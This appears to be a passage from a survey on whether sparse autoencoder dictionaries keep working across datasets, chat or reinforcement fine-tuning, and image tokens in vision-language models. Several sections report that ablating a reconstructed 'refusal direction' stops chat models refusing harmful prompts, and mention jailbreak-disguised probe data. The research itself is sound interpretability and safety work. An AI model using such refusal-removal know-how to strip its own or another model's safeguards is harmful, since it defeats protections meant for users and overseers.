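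Dorrell tested this on an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 Small. On the kind of web text the SAE was trained on, none of 14 million feature pairs were nested. English Wikipedia had no nested pairs either, but French Wikipedia, German Wikipedia and computer code did. A feature for French loan words in English text was active across much of French Wikipedia, including every time a grammatical feature for words like "as" was active. In code, a feature for stray spaces in prose became active on indentation. A feature that had responded to islands and beaches in ordinary web text was active on deeper indentation and was nested inside the first.

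GPT-2 was the same throughout, so its use of these features hadn't changed. Their encoder rows overlapped with something common in code and rare in prose. A researcher who relied on the old label would wrongly conclude that GPT-2 represents beaches when it processes a nested loop.

The test takes little compute, and it seems a natural one to run on image tokens. Passing it doesn't prove that a dictionary is ideal, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and because Dorrell derived it for a version of the problem with an L1 penalty and no encoder constraint. The number of nested pairs also doesn't measure how much worse the reconstruction gets.

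### Dictionaries learn what their data contains

A feature can also be missing because the concept was too rare in the SAE's training data for the SAE to learn it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* by training two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. One was trained on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on conversations between people and chatbots. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with the same settings.

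| SAE trained on | Tested on | Active features per token | Explained variance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Pile | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |
| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |

Each SAE still works on the other kind of data, but it explains about six percentage points less variance than the SAE trained on that data and uses more features.

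The damage to one concept, refusal, was much greater. Chat models have a "refusal direction", which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Removing it makes a model stop refusing. Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from as few features as possible. A single feature from the chat SAE did better than 32 features from the Pile SAE. Removing that feature's direction from the model prevented refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

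The closest feature in the Pile SAE was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often discusses harm but contains few harmful requests, so an SAE with a limited number of features learns the broader concept of harm. A wider dictionary might learn both concepts, but they did not test this.

An SAE trained on the base model (the model before chat training) with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. For this concept, the training text mattered more than which version of the model produced the activations. If that held generally, changed inputs would be a bigger problem for reuse than changed weights. But this result covers only one direction in one small model, and robot training might change a model far more than chat training does.

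Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE per dataset. Reconstruction scores vary little between seeds, so the table's scores are probably reliable, but the comparison of single features is weaker because Paulo and Belrose found that many features differ between seeds. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind provided some support in 2025, in a set of negative results on SAEs. They found that chat data also helped when they trained JumpReLU SAEs on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B. Continuing to train an existing SAE on chat data worked about as well as training one from scratch, which answered a question Kissane and colleagues had left open.

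### Do features carry over to unfamiliar text?

Another way to test features is to build a classifier from them. A linear probe is a classifier, usually a logistic regression, that predicts something about a text from the model's activations. An SAE probe uses the strengths of a few selected features instead. If features correspond to real concepts, an SAE probe should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples, and so work better on unfamiliar texts.

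*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compares SAE probes with logistic regression on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B. The SAE probes used a Gemma Scope dictionary of 131,000 features. Both kinds of probe were trained on eight ordinary datasets and tested on 300 altered examples for each. Three of the test sets were in another language, three had altered names or cartoon characters in place of historical figures, and two were deliberately hard tests of grammar and logical entailment. Logistic regression generally beat the SAE probes.

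One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single feature did this in English with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. On French sentences, the feature's AUC was 0.64. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French.

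They also checked whether the probes had picked up irrelevant features, by having a language model rank the top eight features by relevance and dropping the least relevant. Using only the best feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on this task and 0.052 on the entailment task. These gains are small compared with the drop the shift had caused, so the relevant features themselves didn't carry over.

I would be wrong to read this as a broken dictionary, however.

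The feature detects an English phrase, both before and after the change of language, so its label, "mentions of living rooms", was too broad. The dictionary may well have other features for the French phrase, but nothing in the probe's English training sentences would have made it select them. In these tests, "unfamiliar" text means text unlike the probe's training data, and the dictionary may have been trained on plenty of similar text.

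Smith and colleagues ran a similar test on a harder concept, whether a user's request is harmful. They trained probes on harmful and harmless requests, some disguised with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying). They tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including jailbreaks the probes had never seen. A linear probe on the raw activations was almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training examples. Probes using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the new ones. Continuing to train the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

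Smith and colleagues suggest that a probe with 20 features may do poorly because harmfulness isn't a combination of 20 concepts, because the SAE is missing directions, or because it learned some features badly. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's full reconstruction, which removes the limit on the number of features. These probes scored 0.0018 lower than probes on the raw activations on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on new ones, or 0.039 lower after the extra chat training. The SAE therefore lost some of the information in the model's activations, but on familiar prompts the probes did almost as well with what remained.

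An SAE helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data. An early version had questions only among the harmless requests, and they noticed because a feature for question marks separated the two classes so well. They fixed the data before training the final probes. The fix probably helped the linear probe too.

### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) responded to the probing results by testing the encoder and the dictionary separately. An encoder computes all the feature strengths in one pass, using rules it learned from its training data. A slower alternative is to keep the dictionary fixed and search for the best sparse combination of its features for each activation. This search doesn't depend on which concepts appeared together in training.

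The experiments used artificial data, so that the true directions were known, and left certain combinations of concepts out of the training data. In the smallest example, which has three concepts, the SAE is trained on the first with the second and the second with the third, then tested on the first with the third. With the true dictionary, the slow search reached about 97% accuracy on a simple prediction task with new combinations, even with 10,000 concepts. With the SAE's dictionary, replacing the encoder with the slow search barely helped, because the main problem was that the SAE's directions were wrong.

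These directions were just as wrong before the shift. A feature that points halfway between two concepts can reconstruct them well as long as they always appear together, but the error shows when one appears alone. The faithfulness gap can't detect this, because directions can be individually wrong and still span the right subspace.

Better directions are hard to find at scale. A classical method that alternates between the slow search and updating the dictionary beat linear probes, 92% to 83%, on new combinations with up to 500 concepts. Its directions were also poor when there were thousands of concepts.

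Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried the classical method on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 features and eight text classification tasks. It averaged 95.8% accuracy, compared with 94.6% for a TopK SAE and 95.6% for a probe on the raw activations. But the test texts resembled the training texts, because no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural language. The claim that wrong directions cause the failures under shift is therefore still an extrapolation from artificial data when applied to real models.

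## Does a dictionary survive further training on text?

Chat training and extra training on mathematics or code change a language model's weights, but the model still reads and writes text. This is the mildest test of whether a dictionary can be reused, and researchers often cite it when they apply an old dictionary to a new model. In most models tried so far, the old dictionary still reconstructs the activations fairly well. There is much less evidence on whether its labels are still accurate.

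### Swapping dictionaries between base and chat models

In July 2024, interpretability researchers ran the experiment that later work builds on. They used three base models (Mistral-7B, Qwen1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B) and the chat version of each, and trained a separate SAE on a middle layer of each of the six models, using text from the Pile. They then ran more Pile text through each model and spliced in either its own SAE or the one trained on its base or chat counterpart. Since the kind of text stayed the same, the test mostly isolates the effect of the change in weights.

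These are the results for the chat models, leaving out a small number of unusually large activations:

| Chat model | SAE trained on | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Rise in loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B | Base model | 126 | 98.85% | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 0.43 | 76.1% |
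| Qwen1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 97.64% | 0.24 | 59.2% |
| Gemma 2B | Chat model | 60 | 99.40% | 0.06 | 79.1% |
| Gemma 2B | Base model | 219 | 25.32% | 6.99 | −1,499% |

In Mistral, the base SAE recovers almost as much of the loss as the chat model's own SAE, but it explains eight percentage points less variance and uses more features. The two SAEs' loss recovered is similar partly because it is measured against zeroing the layer, which raises the loss from 1.70 to 10.37. On that scale, the gap of 0.16 percentage points is a small difference in loss, about 0.014, but the base SAE still raises the loss by about a sixth more than the chat SAE does.

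The rest of the reason is that explained variance, unlike the loss, counts parts of the activation that hardly affect the next token. The base SAE probably misses some of what chat training added, but that information hardly matters for predicting a web page.

In Qwen, the base SAE explains 17 points less variance than the chat SAE but harms the model's predictions less. Chat training had made Qwen worse at predicting web text, raising its loss on the Pile from 2.29 to 2.99. The base SAE's reconstructions can only use directions it learned from the base model, so they may have removed some of the change that caused this. If so, the base SAE scored well by partly undoing the chat training rather than by representing it faithfully.

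The team also tried about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a set of instructions for training chatbots, and measured the SAEs on Mistral's answers. The chat SAE's explained variance fell from 69.2% on the Pile to 54.4%, and the base SAE reached 49.7%. Changing the text lowered explained variance by about 15 points, and using the base model's SAE lowered it by about another 5. Loss recovered stayed above 97% for both SAEs, although both roughly tripled the model's loss, from 0.16 to 0.46 and 0.49.

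### Where the swap fails

The excluded activations came from about 0.2% of the tokens in Mistral's chat model, nearly all of them newlines or the marker that begins a text. Including them lowers the base SAE's explained variance from 60.9% to 32.2% in Mistral and from 59.2% to −160% in Qwen. A negative value means that the SAE does worse than always outputting the average activation. The chat models' own SAEs are almost unaffected because they had learned to reconstruct such activations.

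Repairing this failure took little extra training. The team continued training Mistral's base SAE on 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with the 800 million used for an SAE trained from scratch. The updated SAE explained 65.4% of the variance with the large activations included, and it used fewer features per token than the chat SAE. The team didn't check whether the updated SAE's features were as interpretable.

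SAE transfer failed on Gemma 2B even without the large activations. In the opposite direction, when the chat SAE was applied to the base model, an average of 6,928 of the 32,768 features were active on each token. These SAEs used ReLU, which does not limit the number of active features. The team found that chat training had changed Gemma 2B's weights unusually far compared with other fine-tuned models. This is a plausible explanation for the failure, but it is based on only one case.

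A later project tested two models with more specialised fine-tuning, a version of Mistral-7B for mathematics and a version of Gemma 2B for Python code. It used existing SAEs for the two base models, along with the text used to train those SAEs. Before applying the SAEs, the researchers measured how similar the original and fine-tuned models' activations were on the same tokens.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, Python |
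|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between old and new activations | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Rise in loss from the SAE, before and after fine-tuning | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.51, 4.21 |
| Explained variance, before and after | 68%, 58% | 97%, −1,027% |
| Average agreement of a feature's activations | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The last row shows the token-by-token correlation of feature strengths, averaged over about 1,000 features in each SAE. In Mistral, most features behaved almost exactly as before. In Gemma, about a tenth still had a correlation above 0.8, even though overall reconstruction had collapsed. Some features may therefore survive even when the dictionary looks useless on average, though the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

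These results don't show that code does more damage than mathematics. The Python model started from the chat version of Gemma 2B, so it had already gone through the training that broke the dictionary in the earlier experiment. The test also used general text, so it is weak evidence of how well either dictionary would work on the code or mathematics that the new models were made for.

The problem does not extend to the whole Gemma family. Lieberum and colleagues tested their Gemma Scope SAEs, trained on the base Gemma 2 9B, on the chat version of the model. For comparison, they trained new SAEs on the chat model, using ordinary documents wrapped in its chat format. On 1,024 of the chat model's answers, the base SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than the new ones did. The gap in FVU was larger, as it had been in Mistral.

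Lieberum and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and adds a few chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a dictionary that lacks the new features would worsen the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) more than the loss. They didn't test this directly.

They also found that splicing in a base SAE sometimes lowered the chat model's loss on the user's side of a conversation. Chat training rewards good answers, not accurate prediction of the user's questions, so a reconstruction that pulls the chat model back towards the base model can improve those predictions. This supports the reading of the Qwen result above. Rescaling the chat model's activations to the base model's average length did not help, so a difference in activation length does not fully explain the remaining gap.

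### Old features, new uses

A dictionary could still reconstruct activations but use different features to do it. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens in chat training. They trained TopK SAEs at three depths in each of six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, and changed the text and the weights separately.

Moving from web text to chat conversations, with the base model unchanged, raised FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. As in the Mistral test, the change in inputs did more damage than the change in weights. FVU rose very little in either step for the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

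They then looked for tokens on which chat training had changed the activations substantially. They ran the same web text through each base model and its chat version and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. Depending on the depth, these were 13% to 17% of all tokens in the median model. For each one, they compared the SAE's error with the distance between the two activations:

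$$\text{ER} = \frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} \rVert_2^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}} - x_{\text{base}} \rVert_2^2}$$

A ratio below 1 means that the reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the base SAE could represent at least part of what had changed. They also measured how many active features the two activations shared, where $A$ denotes a set of active features:

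$$\text{IR} = \frac{|A_{\text{base}} \cap A_{\text{chat}}|}{|A_{\text{base}} \cup A_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The overlap was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each SAE keeps 100 features per token, so about 18 to 67 of them stayed the same. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, where the old directions remain useful but are active in different places.

The low overlap is easy to overinterpret because these tokens were chosen for their changed activations. A TopK SAE also always selects 100 features, so a random change of the same size might replace many of the weaker ones too. The paper doesn't report that comparison. Since 83% to 87% of tokens had a cosine of at least 0.9, similar activations may still be the main reason dictionaries transfer.

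Their stronger evidence concerns refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They took the SAE trained on the base model and picked the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the base model's. Only five features appeared in both sets. They then used each set to rebuild the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible.

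The refusal direction rebuilt from features picked from the chat model had a cosine of 0.51 with the real one, compared with 0.34 for features picked from the base model. Although a cosine of 0.51 captures only about a quarter of the real direction's squared length, removing the direction rebuilt from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the real direction did. With the base model's features, the share fell only to about 70%. On harmless prompts, adding the rebuilt direction caused refusals about half the time with the chat model's features and less than 5% of the time with the base model's.

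So a dictionary made before chat training can contain features that control a behaviour the model learned afterwards. It is harder to say what this means for the features' labels, because Galichin and colleagues don't report what the 64 features had responded to in web text. They measured activations at the last token before the answer, but gave the chat model its usual chat format and the base model a plain instruction followed by a line break. Some of the difference between the two sets could therefore come from the format rather than the weights.

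### How many features change?

Fine-tuning on a narrow task seems to concentrate its changes in a small share of the features. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 7B chat model on 817 worked mathematics problems and used the same SAE to compare its features before and after training. Of the 28,672 features, 100 accounted for 25% of the total change. Setting the most changed features to zero quickly lowered accuracy on mathematics problems, while zeroing random features had little effect.

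The zeroing test is weaker evidence than it seems. Features that change a lot on mathematics problems must be active on them, but most randomly chosen features are probably inactive there, so zeroing those would have little effect anyway. Equally active features that had not changed would have been a fairer control.

Putting worked solutions in the original model's prompt, without any training, shifted many of the same features as fine-tuning. Of the 100 features that changed most with the prompt, 57 were also among the 100 that changed most in training, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. At least some of the effect of fine-tuning therefore resembles the effect of changing the prompt, which fits the idea that training makes new use of old features.

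Zhang and colleagues assume that each feature keeps its meaning after fine-tuning, and cite the Gemma Scope report as support. But the check in that report covered reconstruction error and loss, which don't measure meaning. Labels especially need rechecking for features whose strength has changed a lot.

Reinforcement learning appears to leave the common features largely unchanged. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base to solve mathematics and coding problems by rewarding correct answers. They used a fixed SAE, trained on web text, to help decide which tokens to credit, so they needed it to keep working as the model changed. To check that it did, they fed the same solutions to the model before and after training.

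| Task and training algorithm | Cosine of activation and reconstruction, before | After | Overlap of the 1,000 most often active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, GRPO | 0.957 | 0.932 | 94.3% |
| Mathematics, GSPO | 0.957 | 0.940 | 94.8% |
| Code, GRPO | 0.952 | 0.945 | 96.6% |
| Code, GSPO | 0.952 | 0.949 | 97.1% |

GRPO and GSPO are two ways of updating a model from rewards. The overlap is high, but it measures only how often features are active, not on which tokens, and it excludes the many rarer features in this 65,536-feature dictionary.

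The cosines also make the reconstructions seem better than they are. By the same $1-c^2$ rule as for a rotated feature, the share of the activation's squared length that even the best rescaling of the reconstruction would miss rose by more than half for mathematics with GRPO, from 8.4% to 13.1%. For code, it rose only from 9.4% to 10.7%.

The training was also fairly gentle, lasting 250 steps and including a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions. Zhao and colleagues report the stability figures only for models trained with their own method, which used the SAE in the training signal, so ordinary reinforcement learning might give different numbers.

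### Are any of the features really new?

An old dictionary can't contain a direction that the model only acquired later. To look for such directions, researchers use crosscoders, which are SAEs trained on two models at once. A crosscoder computes one set of feature strengths from both models' activations and gives each feature two directions:

$$\hat{x}_{\text{base}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{base}} + b_{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}_{\text{chat}} = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^{\text{chat}} + b_{\text{chat}}$$

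If the norm of $d_i^{\text{base}}$ is close to zero and the norm of $d_i^{\text{chat}}$ is not, the feature seems to exist only in the chat model. Early crosscoder work found many such features and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced them.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the training method itself can produce this pattern. Standard crosscoders use an L1 penalty on the length of each feature's direction in both models. If a concept is present but weak in the base model, training may reduce the penalty by shrinking its base direction to zero. The feature then looks new, although both models represent the concept. Minder and colleagues identified two such problems with the L1 loss and developed a test, Latent Scaling, that measures more accurately how much of each feature is present in each model.

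In Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the standard crosscoder made many of these errors. Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations across a batch, prevented many of them. The new crosscoder still found features specific to the chat model that affected its behaviour, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

Chat training therefore seems to reuse old features and add some new ones, though the distinction isn't sharp. In the same pair of models, Galichin and colleagues partly rebuilt the refusal direction from 64 old features, and a crosscoder could reasonably classify a direction that needs so many old features as new. Either way, someone reusing a dictionary has the same practical problem, because no single old feature is labeled "refusal".

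### What predicts whether a dictionary will transfer?

Two checks take little compute and don't require a new SAE. The first compares the weights before and after training, which would have flagged Gemma 2B. The second runs the same text through both versions of the model and compares their activations. In the mathematics and code test, the dictionary worked at an average cosine of 0.96 and failed at 0.67, but these values don't establish a threshold because the test covered only two models, with none in between.

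A low cosine also doesn't always mean failure. Base SAEs could still capture much of the change on tokens where the cosine was below 0.9, as long as the new activations were combinations of directions the SAE already had. If training had rotated every direction in the same way, the old dictionary could fail badly, but a single affine map might repair it. Neither check distinguishes these cases or shows whether a feature is still active on the same content.

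Images make both checks less useful. A vision-language model is easy to compare with its original language model on text, but not on images. The two models could have nearly identical activations on every sentence, while the activations on image tokens lie far from anything the dictionary was trained on. Even within text, moving from web pages to chat conversations hurt the dictionary more than the change in weights did.

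Teaching a model images and robot actions also often takes more training than these text experiments used. The mathematics fine-tuning used 817 examples and the reinforcement learning lasted 250 steps, far less than the image and robot training used to build OpenVLA.

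## Can a dictionary trained on text read image tokens?

An SAE trained only on text can contain features that respond to pictures. The first hint came in 2024, when Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on text activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that takes both text and images. Some features also responded to images of the things they represented in text. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the Golden Gate Bridge feature as an example.

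This result is encouraging, but it doesn't test whether a dictionary still works after the model's weights change. Claude could already process images when Templeton and colleagues trained the SAEs, so only the inputs were new. A few striking examples are also weak evidence about a dictionary with millions of features.

### Text labels on pictures

Chen, Gallifant and colleagues ran a broader test on LLaVA-Gemma, a vision-language model that Intel built on the first-generation Gemma 2B. They applied existing text-trained SAEs for Gemma 2B, with 16,384 features each, to the 576 image tokens that LLaVA-Gemma makes from each picture. The pictures were 10,000 small photographs from CIFAR-100, 100 from each of 100 classes. The researchers dropped every feature that occurred more than 1,000 times across the pictures, then looked up the labels of the features that occurred most often in a class.

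The table gives the top feature for four classes, with the number of pictures out of 100 in which it occurred.

| Picture | Layer 0 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Cooking recipes and server deployment (30) | Underwater animals and marine research (88) | Ocean animals and their habitats (77) |
| Skyscraper | Real estate listings and office spaces (11) | Physical structures or buildings (68) | Buildings and structures (87) |
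| Boy | Sports teams and community organisations (17) | Traditional clothing (87) | Clothing products (89) |
| Cloud | Possessive pronouns (4) | Aerial activities (62) | Divine creation and celestial glory (92) |

At layer 0 the labels are mostly nonsense, but by layers 10 to 12 most of them fit the picture or are at least related to it. The underwater feature is also fairly specific to dolphins. It occurred in 88% of the dolphin pictures and, given the cut-off of 1,000 pictures, in at most 912 of the 9,900 others, or about 9%.

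But the same arithmetic applies to features whose labels are wrong. At layer 12, a feature for cloud computing occurred in 89 of the 100 pictures of clouds, and at layer 10 a feature for ageing skin occurred in 59. These features pick out clouds, but someone who relied on their labels would badly misunderstand what the model was doing. The cloud computing feature may occur because the image tokens end up near the word "cloud" and activate whatever that word activates. An SAE trained on the chat version of Gemma 2B had a feature for the word "cloud" in various contexts, and that feature occurred in 80 of the pictures.

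Chen and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to name the class of a picture from its feature strengths. Its macro F1, a per-class accuracy score averaged over all classes, nearly matched the 0.85 of LLaVA-Gemma's vision encoder. A classifier trained on only the token that marks the end of the image scored 0.48. Features from layer 10 worked best, and recording only whether each feature was active helped.

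This shows that the features retain most of the information needed to tell the classes apart. It doesn't show that their labels are right, because the classifier never uses the labels. Its accuracy would be the same if a feature labeled "cloud computing" were relabeled "clouds in the sky". Thousands of random directions might also retain much of this information, and Chen and colleagues don't report that control.

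They don't give a reconstruction error either. This omission is especially serious for Gemma 2B, because SAEs for the base model failed on its chat version even when the input was text. The apt labels could therefore describe only a small part of each image token, with the rest not captured by the dictionary.

### Where image tokens begin to resemble text

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) measured reconstruction as well as labels at every layer. They connected the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to CLIP, a vision encoder trained to match pictures with captions, and froze both. They trained only a linear projector between the two, first on about 595,000 captioned images and then on 665,000 examples of instructions and answers. The setup therefore changed only the language model's inputs.

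The resulting model works, but not very well. It correctly answered 39.6% of the questions on GQA, a test about everyday scenes. LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose training also updated the language model, scored 62.0%.

Venhoff and colleagues applied Gemma Scope dictionaries to the 256 image tokens and recorded the reconstruction error and the share of features that were active. To check the feature labels, they dropped features that were common across images or in ordinary text, then took the three most active features for each image and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels strongly matched something in the picture. For comparison, they also ran the relevant information through the language model as plain text.

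The dictionaries came from the base version of Gemma 2 2B, but the backbone was the chat version. Any error from this small mismatch should affect the plain text too, so this comparison accounts for it.

In the early layers, image tokens had high reconstruction errors and activated many features, whose labels rarely fit. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that the language model gradually turns pictures into the features it uses for words, and that the projector's output doesn't suit the early layers.

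However, the model may make little use of the image tokens by the layers where the labels fit. Rajaram and colleagues studied LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a vision-language model whose developers also trained the backbone on images. They set all the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time and scored how coherent the model's description of the picture was. Doing this in an early layer ruined the description, but after layer 12 it made almost no difference. The information had apparently moved to the text tokens by then.

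That result came from a different model, and a coherent description can still be wrong, so it doesn't settle what happens in Gemma. But it is a worry for anyone who wants to explain a model's behaviour, because the text-trained dictionary might give sensible labels only for tokens that no longer affect the answer.

Late alignment could also harm the model itself. Many vision-language models recall facts less well than the language models they are built on. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues argue in *Too Late to Recall* that to answer a factual question about a picture, a model must first form a representation of the thing shown and then recall facts about it. If the representation is complete only in the later layers, the layers that usually recall facts may already have run.

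Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late convergence in the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2, but not in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the Llama model, image tokens activated many features and had high reconstruction errors at every layer. Yet it scored 41.0% on GQA, close to the 43.5% of the smaller Gemma model with the same vision encoder. Image tokens can evidently be useful to a language model without resembling its text activations at any layer.

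### Do a word and a picture share a direction?

A text-trained feature would work poorly on images if the model represented the same concept along different directions in text and in images. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2026) reports such differences in CLIP and three similar models, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2. Unlike a language model, which generates text, each of these has one encoder for images and another for text, which turn a whole picture or caption into a single vector. Training pulls the vectors of matching pictures and captions together, so one might expect the directions for a concept to be unusually similar in the two.

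Lee and colleagues write the vector of an image, $x$, and of its caption, $y$, as sums of the same concepts at the same strengths $z_i$, but let the directions differ:

$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

They estimated the directions by training one SAE on images and another on captions, then looking for pairs of features whose strengths were correlated across captioned photographs. Even when the correlation was 0.8 or higher, the two directions usually differed. One pair of features for baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a cosine similarity of 0.58 between its directions.

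The calculation used for a rotated feature implies that a dictionary with only the text direction would detect baseball in a picture at 58% of its strength and miss 66% of its energy. However, some of the difference may come from SAE training.

Lee and colleagues also analysed a simplified SAE trained on both kinds of vector. If it has enough features, it reconstructs best by learning one for the picture of a concept and another for the word. A strong enough penalty can force the two into a single feature, whose direction lies halfway between the original two. If $\rho$ is the cosine between the original directions, the shared feature misses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the energy, which is 21% for the baseball pair.

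One solution is to keep two SAEs and match the features that are active together. Searching for a picture's caption with the matched features ranked the right caption first 16.0% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the best alternative. So a feature in one SAE can correspond to a feature in the other even though their directions differ.

A vision-language model with a language model as its backbone may behave differently. Its projector is trained to help the backbone produce the right words, so training should favor directions that the backbone already responds to. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) offers preliminary evidence that images and text share SAE features in LLaVA 1.5. For most of the classes examined, the features most active on images of the class overlapped with those most active on text about it.

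The steering results of Rajaram and colleagues are less encouraging. They tried to make LLaVA-NeXT describe one kind of object as another by adding a vector to its image tokens. Vectors computed from pictures worked. For example, when they steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", the model described a picnic. But vectors computed from the class names, using either the model's output vocabulary or its activations on the words, did no better than random vectors.

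Their explanation is that image tokens come to share more features with text in later layers, where the model no longer uses those tokens to write its description. In the earlier layers, where changing the tokens has an effect, the text directions are the wrong ones.

*Text Steers Vision* reports the opposite result for more abstract concepts. Adding the text backbone's vectors for ideas such as "counting" and "spatial relationships" to a vision-language model's activations improved performance by up to 34.2% on counting tasks and 15.8% on spatial reasoning. The two findings may be compatible. A vector for counting could change how the model approaches a question without changing which objects it recognises, so it could help even if it matches no direction in the image tokens' activations.

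### Training the projector to fit the dictionary

Kravets and colleagues asked whether one could make the image tokens fit an existing dictionary. Their method, VISTA, keeps the vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs frozen, and trains only a linear projector. It adds the reconstruction error of the text-trained SAEs to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l\in M}\lVert \hat{e}_l - e_l\rVert_2^2$$

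Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the loss for predicting the words of the answer, $e_l$ is the image tokens' activations at layer $l$, and $\hat{e}_l$ is the SAE's reconstruction of them. $M$ is the set of layers where the penalty applies, the first five in the main experiments. The projector is therefore trained to produce image tokens that help with the answer and that the text-trained dictionary can reconstruct.

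The matching rate is the share of images for which at least one of the three most active features had a label that fitted the picture. It rose threefold on average across layers for Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on pictures without captions. The reconstruction error of image tokens also matched that of text from the first layer on, even in Llama, where it otherwise never did.

The improvement also carried over to other kinds of image. The matching rate was 63% on images like those used in training and 58% on a set that included sketches, clip art and paintings. But the measure is lenient, since only one of three labels has to fit and a language model decides whether it does.

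How much the penalty lowers scores depends on the model. The table shows GQA and POPE scores without and with the penalty. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture.

| Language model | Vision encoder | GQA, without and with | POPE F1, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | CLIP | 43.0, 41.0 | 80.2, 75.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 | 43.5, 42.1 | 72.5, 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | CLIP | 49.6, 44.2 | 82.5, 77.0 |
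| Gemma 2 9B | DINOv2 | 47.4, 47.3 | 83.0, 82.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CLIP | 41.3, 44.5 | 76.5, 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DINOv2 | 41.0, 51.6 | 78.5, 83.3 |

Gemma usually lost a little accuracy, though the larger version lost more than five points on both tests when paired with CLIP. Llama improved in every case. On MME, a broader benchmark, the perception score fell in every Gemma setup, including those with a third vision encoder, and rose in every Llama setup. Kravets and colleagues suggest that the penalty acts as a helpful constraint on some larger models. Llama may also have had the most room to improve, because its image tokens were the worst aligned at the start.

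They then tested whether the text features had the right effects on images. They took 100 photographs and selected the image tokens covering one object in each. They added or subtracted one of the text-trained dictionary's directions at those tokens only. Another language model judged whether the model's description of the photograph changed as intended.

| Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2 | Object removed | Object replaced |
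|---|---|---|
| Ordinary projector | 12 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| Projector trained with VISTA | 96 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

These counts include cases in which the model also invented other details. Without those, VISTA succeeded in 47 removals and 59 replacements. After a removal, the model tends to describe something else in the object's place. For example, after the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person sitting there.

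The choice of vision encoder mattered too. With CLIP, replacement worked in only 11 of 100 photographs, even with the penalty. CLIP represents the locations of objects poorly. When a feature for an object was active, the token that activated it most was on that object only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for DINOv2.

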